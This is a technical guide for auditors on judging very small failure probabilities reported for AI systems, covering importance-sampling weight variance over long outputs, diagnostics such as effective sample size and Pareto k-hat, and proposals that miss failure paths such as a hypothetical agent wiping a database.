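For an AI system with a bound of 10⁻⁹ and a goal of 10⁻¹¹, raising confidence from 90% to 95% takes about 755 million runs without a failure. Ten thousand such runs multiply the odds by only 1.00001, so an assessor who is 95% confident after that test must have been almost exactly 95% confident before it.

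Under this approach, one failure greatly increases the testing needed. With the same 90% starting confidence, supporting a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ takes about 190 million miles if there are no fatalities and 3.88 billion, about 20 times as many, if there is one. No amount of fatality-free driving supports a bound below g, because the stated belief gives no reason to expect a lower rate.

A "conservative" estimate is also conservative only for the claim it was calculated for. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst prior for one claim is not the worst for another. A figure that is cautious about the next run may be optimistic about the next million runs, so the assessor has to redo the calculation for each claim.

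The prior can also include doubt about whether the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao gave an assessor a 5% prior probability that test results were positively correlated. As clean tests accumulated, worst-case confidence in the bound rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. This happens because a very long clean record is unlikely even for a good system, if its failures are independent and it can fail at all. A bad system can easily produce such a record if all its tests are too easy or the judge misses its failures, so after enough clean tests, correlation becomes the better explanation. The evaluator can prevent this by showing that the tests and judge catch failures, for instance by planting some.

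Developers can also gather evidence during deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes earlier work by Bishop and others on "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers start with a limited release to limit the risk, then use its safe operation as evidence for a wider one.

### How far recent AI testing has reached

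In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (ICML, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to measure the rare mistakes of models that are right more than 99.9% of the time. They took nine school-level word problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each question several times, and a wrong majority answer counted as a failure.

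The failures clustered in particular versions of the problems. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. The researchers used such patterns to build a proposal distribution over the inputs for importance sampling. The largest saving was for Gemini on one problem with 16 votes per question, where this method needed 156 times fewer runs than direct sampling for an equally narrow interval. With four votes, that saving almost disappeared. No other pairing of model and problem reduced the number of runs by more than a factor of about 17, and some didn't reduce it at all.

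Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. Most of the precise estimates, with relative standard errors of around 1%, were for failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. On one problem, for example, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time, which is about 250,000 times one in a billion. Some pairings produced no failures in a million trials. For these, the researchers report an exact 99% interval from zero to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, and the upper end is still 5,300 times one in a billion.

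They could also check their intervals in a way that someone estimating a failure probability near 10⁻⁹ cannot. They had stored between 16 and 40 answers per question, and drew a billion samples from this store to get a nearly exact value for comparison. They reported savings only for settings in which the intervals contained that value about 99% of the time. The billion samples reuse at most a few million stored answers per problem, so even this check would probably miss a one-in-a-billion mistake.

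### The gap that the estimator must justify

The auditor can now put a number on how much of a reported figure rests on the estimator. Take n as the number of independent runs of the tested model that the evaluator made, or could have made on the same budget, and compute

gap = (3/n) / reported probability

For a reported 10⁻⁹:

| Clean direct runs | 95% upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 |
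| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 30 |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |

If the direct runs included failures, the auditor should use the exact upper limit instead of 3/n. If the report gives its own 95% upper limit, the auditor should use that instead of the estimate, so that the comparison is between two upper limits.

Claims of precision need a separate check. Direct testing would need 10¹¹ runs to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a 10% relative standard error. A report of that precision from 10,000 draws therefore implies that the estimator needed ten million times fewer samples than direct testing. The largest reduction in the five-nines study was 156-fold. Importance sampling can achieve a ten-million-fold reduction when the proposal is good enough, as the three-token example showed, but the evaluator has to provide evidence that the proposal they used is good enough.

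## Check whether the importance weights vary too much for the sample size

Importance sampling can replace billions of direct runs when the failing outputs have similar weights. If a few of them have weights thousands of times larger than the rest, the estimate depends on whether the sample includes those few, and most samples don't.

The variance formula given earlier uses r, the share of the proposal's outputs that fail, and D, which measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different failures. If n is the expected number of failures in the sample (N × r), the formula becomes

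relative variance of the estimate = (1 − r + D) / n

The 1 − r part reflects how scarce failures are under the proposal. It can't exceed 1, so with 1,000 failures in the sample it accounts for a relative standard error of at most 3.2%. The D part can be far larger. For the same sample, a D of 100 gives a relative standard error of 32%, and a D of one million gives about 3,200%.

D is a chi-square divergence. It equals the variance of the scaled weights. A failure's scaled weight is its weight divided by the average weight of all the failures the proposal could draw, so the scaled weights average 1.

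Training a proposal to fail more often can make D worse. When Yang and colleagues penalized their proposal too little for departing from the tested model, it concentrated on a few ways of failing and the estimates were far too low. When the penalty was too strong, the proposal rarely failed.

### Small mismatches multiply along the output

Language models are a hard case because an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, work out the consequence for ratios that are independent of one another. Over all the outputs that the proposal can draw, failing or not,

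1 + variance of the weight = (1 + c₁) × (1 + c₂) × … × (1 + c_L)

where L is the number of tokens and each c is the average chi-square divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at that position. Suppose every c is 0.05, so that a typical ratio is about 22% away from 1. The variance of the weight is then 0.6 after ten tokens, 10 after fifty and 130 after a hundred.

That paper is about reinforcement learning, where developers train a model on text from a slightly older version of itself and use the same kind of weights to correct for the difference. *VESPO* (2026), another paper on training, also finds that the variance grows exponentially with length and concludes that plain importance sampling is impractical for long outputs.

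A long output doesn't have to make the weights vary widely, though. A proposal could match the tested model on nearly every token and differ only on the few that decide whether the output fails. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, Yang and colleagues needed about 350 draws for ten-token outputs and 1,100 for fifty-token outputs to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. They didn't test outputs of several hundred tokens, and agent runs are often much longer than that.

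### A 500-token example

The logarithm of a weight is the sum of the logarithms of its token ratios. A sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution, so the weight tends towards a log-normal one. We can use this to calculate what a typical evaluation would report.

Suppose that each of 500 tokens adds 0.05 to the variance of the log weight among failures. A typical token ratio is then too high or too low by a factor of 1.25, which doesn't sound alarming. The total variance, s², is 25, so the standard deviation, s, is 5. A log-normal variable has mean 1 when its logarithm averages −s²/2, which is −12.5 here. The standard formulas then give

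relative variance of the weights: D = e²⁵ − 1 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰

median scaled weight = e^(−12.5) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶

Half of the failures that the proposal draws therefore have weights below four millionths of the average.

Now suppose the evaluator collects 1,000 failures. A normal variable lands more than 3.1 standard deviations above its mean about once in 1,000 draws, so the sample tells the evaluator little about weights beyond that point. The truncated mean is the part of the true mean that comes from weights below it. Multiplying the log weight's bell curve by the weight itself gives another bell curve, shifted up by s standard deviations, so

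truncated mean = Φ(3.1 − s) = Φ(3.1 − 5) = Φ(−1.9) ≈ 0.03

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Weights within the sample's usual range thus supply only 3% of the true value. The largest weight in a typical sample is slightly beyond the cut-off and adds about 3% more. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, the evaluator will typically report something like 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

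More samples help slowly:

| Failures in the sample | Truncated mean, as a share of the true value |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 23% |
| 1 million | 40% |
| 100 million | 73% |
| 10 billion | 91% |

### Most estimates come out too low

Roughly 19 evaluations in 20 would give too low an estimate in this example. The estimator is still unbiased, so a few evaluations must give estimates that are far too high. Half of the tested model's failure probability comes from outputs with scaled weights above 270,000, and the proposal draws one of these about once in 3.5 million failures. About one evaluation in 3,500 would include such an output, and that evaluation's estimate would be at least 270 times the true value.

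*Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables* (Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou) describes the same pattern in physics. The current that leaks through a very thin insulating layer varies log-normally from place to place, so the average over a small area is typically well below the true mean. Even when s² is 4, the most likely value of a single measurement is 1/400 of the mean.

Yang and colleagues saw this with GPT-2. Their estimates for the odd token "TheNitrome", which had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, were widely scattered and mostly too low. Yet this token showed the largest improvement over direct sampling in relative mean squared error (the average squared relative error). An underestimate has a squared relative error of at most 1, even if it is zero, while an estimate 100 times too high has a squared relative error of 9,801. A good score can therefore mean that the estimates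 are nearly always too low and that the test was too short to include one of the huge overestimates.

If the weights are very uneven, an auditor should assume that a single estimate is probably too low. Getting similar answers from a few repeated evaluations doesn't remove the problem, because most of the repetitions will miss the same large weights.

### How many samples are enough

The most useful theorem on sample size uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here the target is q*, the tested model conditioned on failure, and

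KL(q*‖q) = Σ q*(y) ln[q*(y) / q(y)]

This is the average, over outputs drawn from the target, of the log of the target's probability divided by the proposal's. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that to get the ratio of the estimate to the truth close to 1, an evaluator needs roughly

N ≈ e^KL(q*‖q)

draws from the proposal. This holds if the log ratio stays close to its average for outputs drawn from the target. If the log ratio typically varies by s, then raising the exponent by a few times s gives enough draws, and lowering it by a few times s gives too few, so that the estimate will probably fall short.

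The theorem gives the total number of draws needed, including those that don't fail. To get the number of failures needed, multiply by r, or equivalently use the KL divergence from the target to the proposal's failures alone. In the 500-token example, that divergence is s²/2, or 12.5, so the evaluator needs about e^12.5, or 270,000, failures. If half the proposal's outputs fail, that takes 540,000 draws.

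This figure is rough. Since s is 5, moving the exponent by s in either direction changes the count by a factor of about 150, to 1,800 or 40 million. At 270,000 failures, the truncated mean is only 30% of the true value. *Limit Theorems for the Alloy-type Random Energy Model* (2018) gives a sharper result for log-normal weights. As s grows, the sum at exactly this threshold approaches half its expected value, and it reaches the full value only if the exponent is larger by some fixed percentage. Other weight distributions behave similarly. *Limiting Distributions for Sums of Independent Random Products* (2009) shows that sums of products of independent factors approach their mean only if the number of products grows exponentially, at a high enough rate, with the number of factors.

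The sample size calculated from the variance is far larger. D is 7 × 10¹⁰, so the evaluator would need that many failures just to bring the relative standard error down to 100%. The two counts differ because the variance is an average of squared errors, which extremely rare draws can dominate. In the example, half of the average squared weight comes from scaled weights above 2 × 10¹⁶, which occur about once in 10²³ failures drawn from the proposal. No evaluator will see one, and a typical estimate can be close to the truth without them.

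The gap also occurs with weights that aren't log-normal, as in Chatterjee and Diaconis's example of repeated coin tosses. If the proposal is 500 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 500 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, their formula based on the KL divergence gives a sample size of about 24,000, while the one based on the variance gives about 330 million.

A trustworthy error bar takes even more samples than the variance suggests. The usual interval of two standard errors assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, and the paper on the random energy model also shows when that becomes true for log-normal weights:

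| Goal | Failures needed, roughly | When s² = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of about the right size | e^(s²/2) | 270,000 |
| A relative standard error of 100% | e^(s²) | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| A normally distributed estimate | e^(2s²) | 5 × 10²¹ |

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, proves that if the number of samples is well below 1 plus the chi-square divergence, then at least half the time either the weights add up to too much or the sample gives a wrong value for the average squared weight. Evaluators calculate the standard error from the average squared weight, so a sample can be large enough for a fair estimate but much too small for a reliable error bar.

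Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, prove an upper bound on the error. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most 4(1 + χ²)/N, where χ² is the chi-square divergence. Their estimator rescales the weights to add up to 1, so applied to failures it would estimate the share that are of a certain kind, such as deleted databases, rather than the probability of failure. They also prove that a sample much smaller than 1 + χ² is too small, but only if the weights don't vary too much under the target. The log-normal example is far from meeting that condition, so this result doesn't conflict with the figure of 270,000.

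The chi-square divergence can be hard to measure by sampling, as one of Sanz-Alonso's examples shows. The target and the proposal are normal distributions with the same spread, and their means are 3.5 standard deviations apart. Estimating the divergence from 100 million draws gave a necessary sample size of about 10,000. The exact formula in Sanz-Alonso and Wang gives about 170,000, so the 100 million draws missed most of the divergence.

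### What to compute from the logged token probabilities

Chatterjee and Diaconis doubt that their theorem is of much practical use, because calculating the KL divergence requires detailed knowledge of the target, which is what the evaluator lacks. Estimating D directly from the observed weights doesn't solve this. The obvious estimate is

n × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)² − 1

and it can never exceed n − 1. With 1,000 failures it is at most 999, even when the true D is 7 × 10¹⁰. The reported relative standard error therefore always stays below 100%. In the example, the true standard error is about 8,500 times the failure probability.

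The variance of the log weights is much easier to estimate, since a few enormous weights don't dominate it. For each failing output, the auditor adds up ln p − ln q over the tokens, where p and q are the probabilities that the tested model and the proposal gave to each token. The variance of these totals is s². If they are roughly normally distributed, 1,000 failures usually determine s² to within 10%. The auditor can then turn the table's formulas round:

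- If s² is above 2 ln n, the sample is probably too small even for a rough estimate. For 1,000 failures, this limit is 13.8.
- If s² is below ½ ln n, the estimate and its error bar are both plausible as far as these weights show. For 1,000 failures, this limit is 3.5.
- Between the limits, the estimate may be about right, but the auditor shouldn't rely on the error bar.

Staying below 3.5 requires a typical token ratio within about 8% of 1 for 500-token outputs, and within 0.6% for an agent run of 100,000 tokens.

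Plotting the variance of the running total against token position also helps. Zhang and colleagues show that this variance grows linearly if the token ratios are independent and equally variable. A steady climb means that the proposal differs from the tested model throughout the text, and the slope gives a rough estimate of the variance for longer outputs. A sudden jump points to particular tokens on which the two models differ, and the auditor can read those tokens.

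The same logs provide a second estimate to compare with the reported one. If the weights are log-normal, the failure probability is

r × e^(average log weight + s²/2)

In the 500-token example, this estimate would usually come within a factor of three of the truth, while the ordinary estimate would be about 20 times too low. It isn't a safe replacement, because it assumes the bell curve continues well beyond the largest weight in the sample. But if the two estimates are far apart, the answer depends on weights the evaluator hasn't observed. Neither estimate accounts for separate kinds of failure that the proposal never drew.

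These calculations need the raw weights. Software for training language models often modifies them, and an evaluator who reuses such code may not notice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes settings that cap large ratios or discard outputs whose ratio is above a threshold, with example thresholds of 5 and 3. It also describes replacing the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean. Capping makes the estimate look more reliable because the weights vary less, but it shrinks the large weights that contribute most to the estimate. In the 500-token example, a cap of 5 on the scaled weights would make the estimate converge to about 3% of the true value, however many samples the evaluator drew.

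The auditor should also ask which program produced the logged probabilities. The fast program that generates text and the program that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same output, which is why the guide's settings exist. The q in each weight has to be the probability that the generating program used when it drew the token. If the logged values of q are all 1% too low, the weight of a 500-token output will be about 150 times too high.

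## Run the standard diagnostics on the largest weights

The variance of the log weights mostly reflects the bulk of the sample, while the diagnostics in standard statistical software depend more on the largest weights. An auditor can calculate these diagnostics in minutes from the logged token probabilities, but each one can look good when the estimate is bad.

### Keep only the failing outputs

Harmless outputs add nothing to the estimate, but including their weights in the diagnostics can hide every problem. In the earlier example of a proposal that fails half the time, the harmless outputs have weights of 2, while the failing ones have weights around 10⁻⁹. The harmless weights would dominate every diagnostic and make it look excellent, even if a single failing output supplied almost the whole estimate.

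*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) gives an extreme case in which the proposal distribution is identical to the target, so every weight is 1 and the effective sample size equals the number of draws. As the event becomes rarer, the relative error grows without limit, but the effective sample size stays the same.

The remedy is to multiply each weight by f(y), which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and delete the zeros. For quantities that can be zero, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017) instead multiplies the weight by √(1 + f²), so harmless outputs keep their full weight and failing ones get 1.41 times theirs. It's safer to give the software only the failing weights.

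Below, N is the total number of draws, n is the number that failed, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights of those failures. If n is zero, there are no weights to diagnose. This often happens when evaluators apply importance sampling to inputs and the event is very rare, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

### An example with one large weight

Suppose the evaluator draws 2,000 outputs and 1,000 of them fail. Of these, 999 have a weight of 10⁻⁹ and one has a weight of 10⁻⁶. The weights add up to 1.999 × 10⁻⁶, and dividing by 2,000 gives an estimate of almost exactly 10⁻⁹, half of which comes from the single output with the largest weight.

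Suppose also that the proposal draws such an output once in every 1,000 failures on average. The true failure probability is then 10⁻⁹, so this estimate is right. But 37% of samples with 1,000 failures would contain no large weight and would give an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, half the true value.

### The estimated standard error

The relative standard error that software calculates from the sample is

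√[(w₁² + … + wₙ²) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)² − 1/N]

In the example, the largest weight makes up 50% of the total. If the sample misses that weight, the largest share drops to 2.2%, even though the estimate is now wrong by a factor of two.

Low estimates therefore tend to come with small error bars. An evaluator who samples until the error bar looks small enough, or who picks the run with the smallest error bar, will tend to report estimates that are too low.

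Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general result about rules that stop sampling once the estimated variance falls below a set tolerance. For any small tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will very probably be below it, and this size depends only on the tolerance. It is the same for an easy problem as for one that needs a trillion times as many draws, so the rule can't be a valid test of whether the estimate has converged. The theorem shows a flaw in principle but can't be used to predict when a real evaluation will stop, because the sample size it guarantees is far too large (about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1). It also covers only the absolute variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that relative versions have the same flaw but have no proof.

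The 500-token example from the previous section has this problem at a realistic sample size of 1,000 failures. A typical sample gives a relative standard error of about 60%, but the true probability is nearly 20 times the estimate, almost 30 standard errors away.

A large standard error is still a good reason to reject a figure, but an estimate can be bad even when its standard error is small.

### Effective sample size

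The effective sample size is

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

If all the weights are equal, it is n. In the example it is about 4, although there are 1,000 failures. In a typical sample from the 500-token example it is about 3.

This formula uses the same two sums as the standard error, so the effective sample size (ESS) adds no information, but it is easier to interpret. The relative standard error is √(1/ESS − 1/N). If the sample is representative, an ESS of 100 means that the estimate is about as precise as if direct sampling had produced 100 failures, with a relative standard error of about 10%.

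Elvira and colleagues trace the formula to a technical report that Augustine Kong wrote in 1992. In Kong's definition, the effective sample size is the number of draws from the target itself that would give the same variance as the weighted sample. Nobody can usually calculate that, so the familiar formula replaces it after a chain of approximations, one of which drops a term that may not be small. Elvira and colleagues object to several consequences:

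- The formula never gives less than 1. If the variance is infinite, the true effective sample size is zero, but the formula can't show it.
- It can be too optimistic. When the target and the proposal were normal distributions with the same spread and different means, it overstated the true effective sample size in every case, and the gap grew as the means moved apart.
- It takes no account of what the estimate is for. Their suggested correction, applied to failures, is to use only the failing weights, as above.
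- It ignores the outputs themselves. A thousand copies of one output have an ESS of 1,000.

An auditor should check for repetition by counting the distinct failing outputs. Repetition is harmless if there is only one way to fail, as in the three-token example. For an event that many texts could satisfy, such as "gives instructions for a weapon", it suggests that the proposal is concentrated on one of them.

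### The share of the largest weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis doubt that any diagnostic can work if it depends on the accuracy of an importance sampling estimate, as the estimated variance does. They suggest looking at the largest weight's share of the total:

Q = largest weight / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

In the example Q is 50%, and in a typical sample from the 500-token example it is about 57%.

A sample that is much too small misses the outputs with the largest weights. The few sampled outputs whose weights come closest then dominate the total, so Q, the largest weight's share of that total, is large. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* that Q can vary a lot from one run to the next, even in large samples. Because of this variation, Chatterjee and Diaconis use Q's expected value, which they estimate by averaging Q over repeated simulations. They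 suggest accepting the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 1%.

One test of this diagnostic used a problem from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, which involves paths across a 10-by-10 grid that never cross themselves. The largest weight's average share of the total was above 20% at 1,000 draws, fairly small at around 10,000, and tiny at 100,000.

A 1% threshold is quite strict. If no weight is more than 1% of the total, the effective sample size (ESS) is at least 100. The reverse isn't true, since an ESS of 100 allows one weight to be almost 10% of the total. A sample with fewer than 100 failures can't meet the threshold, because even equal weights would each be more than 1%.

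Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that their diagnostic can fail. For example, a proposal might draw each of a million possible outputs with equal probability, while the target gives half its probability to one output and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. A sample of 1,000 draws misses that one output 99.9% of the time. When it does, all the weights in the sample are equal and Q is 0.1%, but the estimate is half the true value.

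### Pareto k-hat

Pareto k-hat uses the pattern among the largest weights to judge how heavy the tail is. The method fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the weights above a cut-off. Under this curve, the probability that such a weight exceeds the cut-off by more than x is

(1 + kx/σ)^(−1/k)

where σ sets the scale and k determines how slowly the probability falls. K-hat is the value of k that the software estimates from the sample.

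Far out in the tail, a weight ten times larger is 10^(1/k) times rarer. That is 100 times rarer if k is 0.5, about 27 times if k is 0.7, and only 10 times if k is 1.

The fitted curve has infinite variance when k is 0.5 or more. To see why, we can divide the tail into bands, each covering weights ten times larger than the band below. Moving up one band multiplies the squared weights by 100 and divides their probability by 10^(1/k). At k = 0.5 these changes cancel, so each band adds the same amount to the average squared weight, and the sum over infinitely many bands is infinite. Above 0.5, each band adds more than the one below it. The average weight becomes infinite in the same way when k reaches 1.

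For n weights, Vehtari and colleagues fit the curve to the largest 0.2n or 3√n, whichever is fewer. They accept a Pareto-smoothed estimate and its error bar if k-hat is below 1 − 1/log₁₀(n) or 0.7, whichever is lower:

| Failing weights | Largest weights used in the fit | Highest acceptable k-hat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 948 | 0.70 |

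The limit on k depends on sample size because a larger k means a heavier tail, which needs more draws. A rule of thumb for the minimum sample size is 10^(1/(1 − k)), which is 100 at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and 10 billion at 0.9. At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws, instead of the usual four.

An estimate can pass this test and still be imprecise. The same paper's approximate formula, which the researchers call optimistic, gives an effective sample size of only about 10 for a sample of exactly the minimum size. That may be enough to get the order of magnitude right, but not to justify a 10% error bar.

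The 0.7 limit is also meant for estimates that use Pareto smoothing, which adjusts the largest weights, but many failure estimates use the raw weights. In one example from the 2017 version of the paper, the tail has a k of two thirds, just inside the limit, yet the raw estimates still made big jumps after 100,000 draws. The researchers found that raw estimates were very stable when k-hat was below one third, and that their errors grew significantly as k approached 0.5. An auditor with a raw estimate should therefore want a k-hat well below 0.5.

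K-hat and the largest share can disagree. With 1,000 failures, the fit uses 94 weights, so one outlier has limited influence on k-hat. If the other weights vary little, one weight can supply half the estimate while k-hat stays below 0.67. The fit also assumes that weights vary continuously. In the example with one large weight, the other 93 weights in the fit are identical, so the fit has no curve to estimate.

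Stan's free *pareto diags* function does the fitting and returns k-hat, the limit for the sample size and the minimum sample size. It also accepts logarithms of weights, which matters because the probability of a long output can be too small for a computer to store as an ordinary number. The limit is correct only if the sample size is the number of failures. If 200 of 10,000 draws are failures and the auditor leaves in the zeros from the other 9,800, the function will use a limit of 0.70 instead of 0.57, and 100 of the 300 "largest weights" in the fit will be zeros.

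### What k-hat means when the weights have an upper limit

A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum output length can produce only a finite number of outputs. If the proposal gives every failing output a probability above zero, there is a largest possible weight, and so the variance must be finite. This is true even of useless proposals, so finite variance is not a good reason to ignore a high k-hat.

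The largest possible weight can be far larger than any weight in the sample. If the ratio for each token can be as high as 2, the upper limit on the weight of a 500-token output is 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Until a sample includes weights near that limit, its average behaves as though there were no limit.

Vehtari and colleagues tested this with 10,000 draws from a proposal whose weights had an upper limit. They increased the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024, which makes mismatches multiply much as they do over a long text. By 128 dimensions, all but a few draws had weights of practically zero. By 512, halving the error took about 16 times as many draws. K-hat rose above 0.7 as the estimates got worse, even though the true variance was finite throughout.

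K-hat therefore describes the part of the tail that the sample has reached. In the 500-token example it would be close to 2, which in practice means that 1,000 failures are far too few for the sample average to be near the true one. Taken literally, a value that high would mean that the weights have no finite average, but they must have one, because the average weight of a failure is the failure probability divided by the proposal's failure rate.

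### Formal tests for finite variance

In *Testing the assumptions behind importance sampling* (2009), Koopman, Shephard and Creal developed statistical tests for whether the weights have finite variance. The usual error bar relies on this assumption, which they say researchers seldom check. They fit a Pareto-type curve to the largest weights and test whether its shape parameter, k, is below 0.5. R-bloggers' *checking for finite variance of importance samplers* describes likelihood ratio, Wald and score versions of the test.

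Whether a sample passes depends heavily on the starting assumption. With 94 weights in the fit, an estimate of k near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.15. A test that assumes finite variance unless the data contradict it at the 5% level would therefore flag a sample only if the estimate is above about 0.75, and a tail with a k of 0.7 would pass about six times in ten. An auditor can instead assume infinite variance until the data rule it out. With 1,000 failures, the estimate would then have to be below about 0.25 for the sample to pass.

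A yes-or-no answer also discards useful information. According to a guest post on Xi'an's blog (2015), estimates don't suddenly get worse when the variance changes from finite to infinite, so the value of k is more informative than whether it is above 0.5. For language models, we already know whether the variance is finite, so the test can only show whether the sample looks as if it came from a distribution with infinite variance.

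### Smoothing and truncation

Capping the largest weights, also called truncation, usually lowers the estimate, which is dangerous because it can make failure look rarer than it is. Vehtari and colleagues describe a common rule, from the statistician Edward Ionides, that sets the cap at the average weight times √n. In the example with one large weight, this cap is 6.3 × 10⁻⁸. Applying it improves the diagnostics, raising the effective sample size from 4 to 226 and reducing the relative standard error from 50% to about 6%, but it also lowers the estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too low by almost a factor of two.

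Pareto smoothing is a gentler method that replaces the largest weights with evenly spaced values from the fitted curve. The weights keep a realistic spread, but no smoothed weight can exceed the largest raw one. The bias is negligible when k is 0.5 or less. When k is above 0.7, the bias dominates the error at any sample size, and the error bar is too small because it measures only random variation. The documentation of the loo package, which implements the method, warns that its effective sample size is over-optimistic when k-hat is above the limit. Smoothing can't fix the estimate in the 500-token example either, because most of the true value comes from weights larger than any in the sample.

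Repeated smoothing is riskier than smoothing once. Tan, Walker and Everitt (2026), in *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, studied a method that moves a sample from the proposal to the target through a series of intermediate distributions, reweighting it at each step. In tests on normal distributions, smoothing the weights at every step made little difference compared with adding more steps. When they smoothed repeatedly without moving the sample points between steps, the bias accumulated and the results were very poor. An evaluator who smooths the weights after every block of tokens could have the same problem.

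Tan and colleagues also found no clear evidence that Pareto smoothing was better than simple truncation. In a predator–prey model, truncation was more accurate than all the Pareto-based methods on all three parameters. When they used a k-hat of 0.7 to decide how far apart the steps should be, the errors were often large. The relationship between k-hat and effective sample size changed with the type of mismatch, so an auditor can't infer one from the other and needs to check both.

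The auditor should ask for the estimate from the raw weights as well as any adjusted estimate. If the two differ substantially, the adjustment removed weights that matter to the result.

### Independent repeats

The most direct check is to repeat the sampling with fresh random draws and see how much the estimates vary. This requires no theory about the tail. In the 500-token example, the highest of ten estimates would typically be tens of times the lowest, so the imprecision would be obvious. The repeats also provide the average largest share that Chatterjee and Diaconis call for.

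If the evaluator has only one run, the auditor can compare the variance of the weights in the first tenth of the draws with the variance in all of them. In the 2017 paper's example with infinite variance, the sample variance was always finite but rose greatly between 100 and 10,000 draws. If the variance keeps rising, the error bar has not settled. A plot of the running estimate can show the same problem, because each very large weight makes the estimate jump.

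The way an evaluator combines repeated runs can also bias the result. A standard method counts each estimate in proportion to one over its squared standard error, so that precise results count for more. Suppose one run of the example includes the large weight and gives 10⁻⁹ with a relative standard error of 50%, while another run misses it and gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ with a relative standard error of 2.2%. The method would count the second run about 2,000 times as heavily as the first, and the combined estimate would be half the true probability. A plain average of runs of equal size avoids this bias.

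Ten runs with 1,000 failures each contain only 10,000 failures. By the rule of three, a group of outputs that makes up less than about 3 in 10,000 of the proposal's failures has at least a 5% chance of appearing in none of the runs, however large its weights are.

The thresholds below are for the raw weights of failing outputs. Failures that are absent from the sample defeat all six diagnostics.

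| Diagnostic | Threshold | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated relative standard error | No larger than the error the claim allows | Becomes smaller when the sample misses large weights |
| Effective sample size | At least 100 for a relative standard error of about 10% | Never falls below 1, and counts copies of one output as separate evidence |
| Share of the largest weight, averaged over repeats | Below 1% | Looks excellent if the weights are equal except for a rare large one that no run drew |
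| Pareto k-hat | Well below 0.5 for a raw estimate; below 1 − 1/log₁₀(n) and 0.7 for a smoothed one | Can miss a single outlier, fails when many weights are identical, and assumes that the tail continues in the same pattern |
| Test for finite variance | Data rule out infinite variance (an estimated k below about 0.25 with 1,000 failures) | A finite variance can still be far too large |
| Independent repeats | Spread no larger than the reported standard error implies | Every repeat uses the same proposal and can miss the same outputs |

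## Look for ways of failing that the proposal never sampled

Suppose an agent can destroy a company's database either by issuing a delete command (path A) or by restoring an empty backup over the live data (path B). The evaluator had delete commands in mind when building the proposal, so it samples path A half the time and path B almost never. For simplicity, suppose also that all outputs on the same path have the same weight.

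| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the tested model | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability under the proposal | 1/2 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Importance weight | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10 |
| Average number in 10,000 draws | 5,000 | 0.001 |

The true failure probability is 1.001 × 10⁻⁶, and nearly all of it comes from path B. But 999 of every 1,000 evaluations with 10,000 draws contain no path B failure. The evaluator then reports 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low, with a relative standard error of 1%. All the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is about 5,000, the largest weight's share is 0.02% and the variance of the log weights is zero.

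In the remaining evaluation, one path B failure adds 10/10,000, or 10⁻³, to the estimate, which is now a thousand times too high. The average over all evaluations is still right:

(0.999 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.001 × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The true relative standard error is about 3,200%. In the evaluation that samples path B, a single weight supplies almost the entire estimate and the diagnostics look terrible. An evaluator who discards that evaluation as an outlier also discards the only evidence of path B. Ten independent repeats have only a 1% chance of sampling path B.

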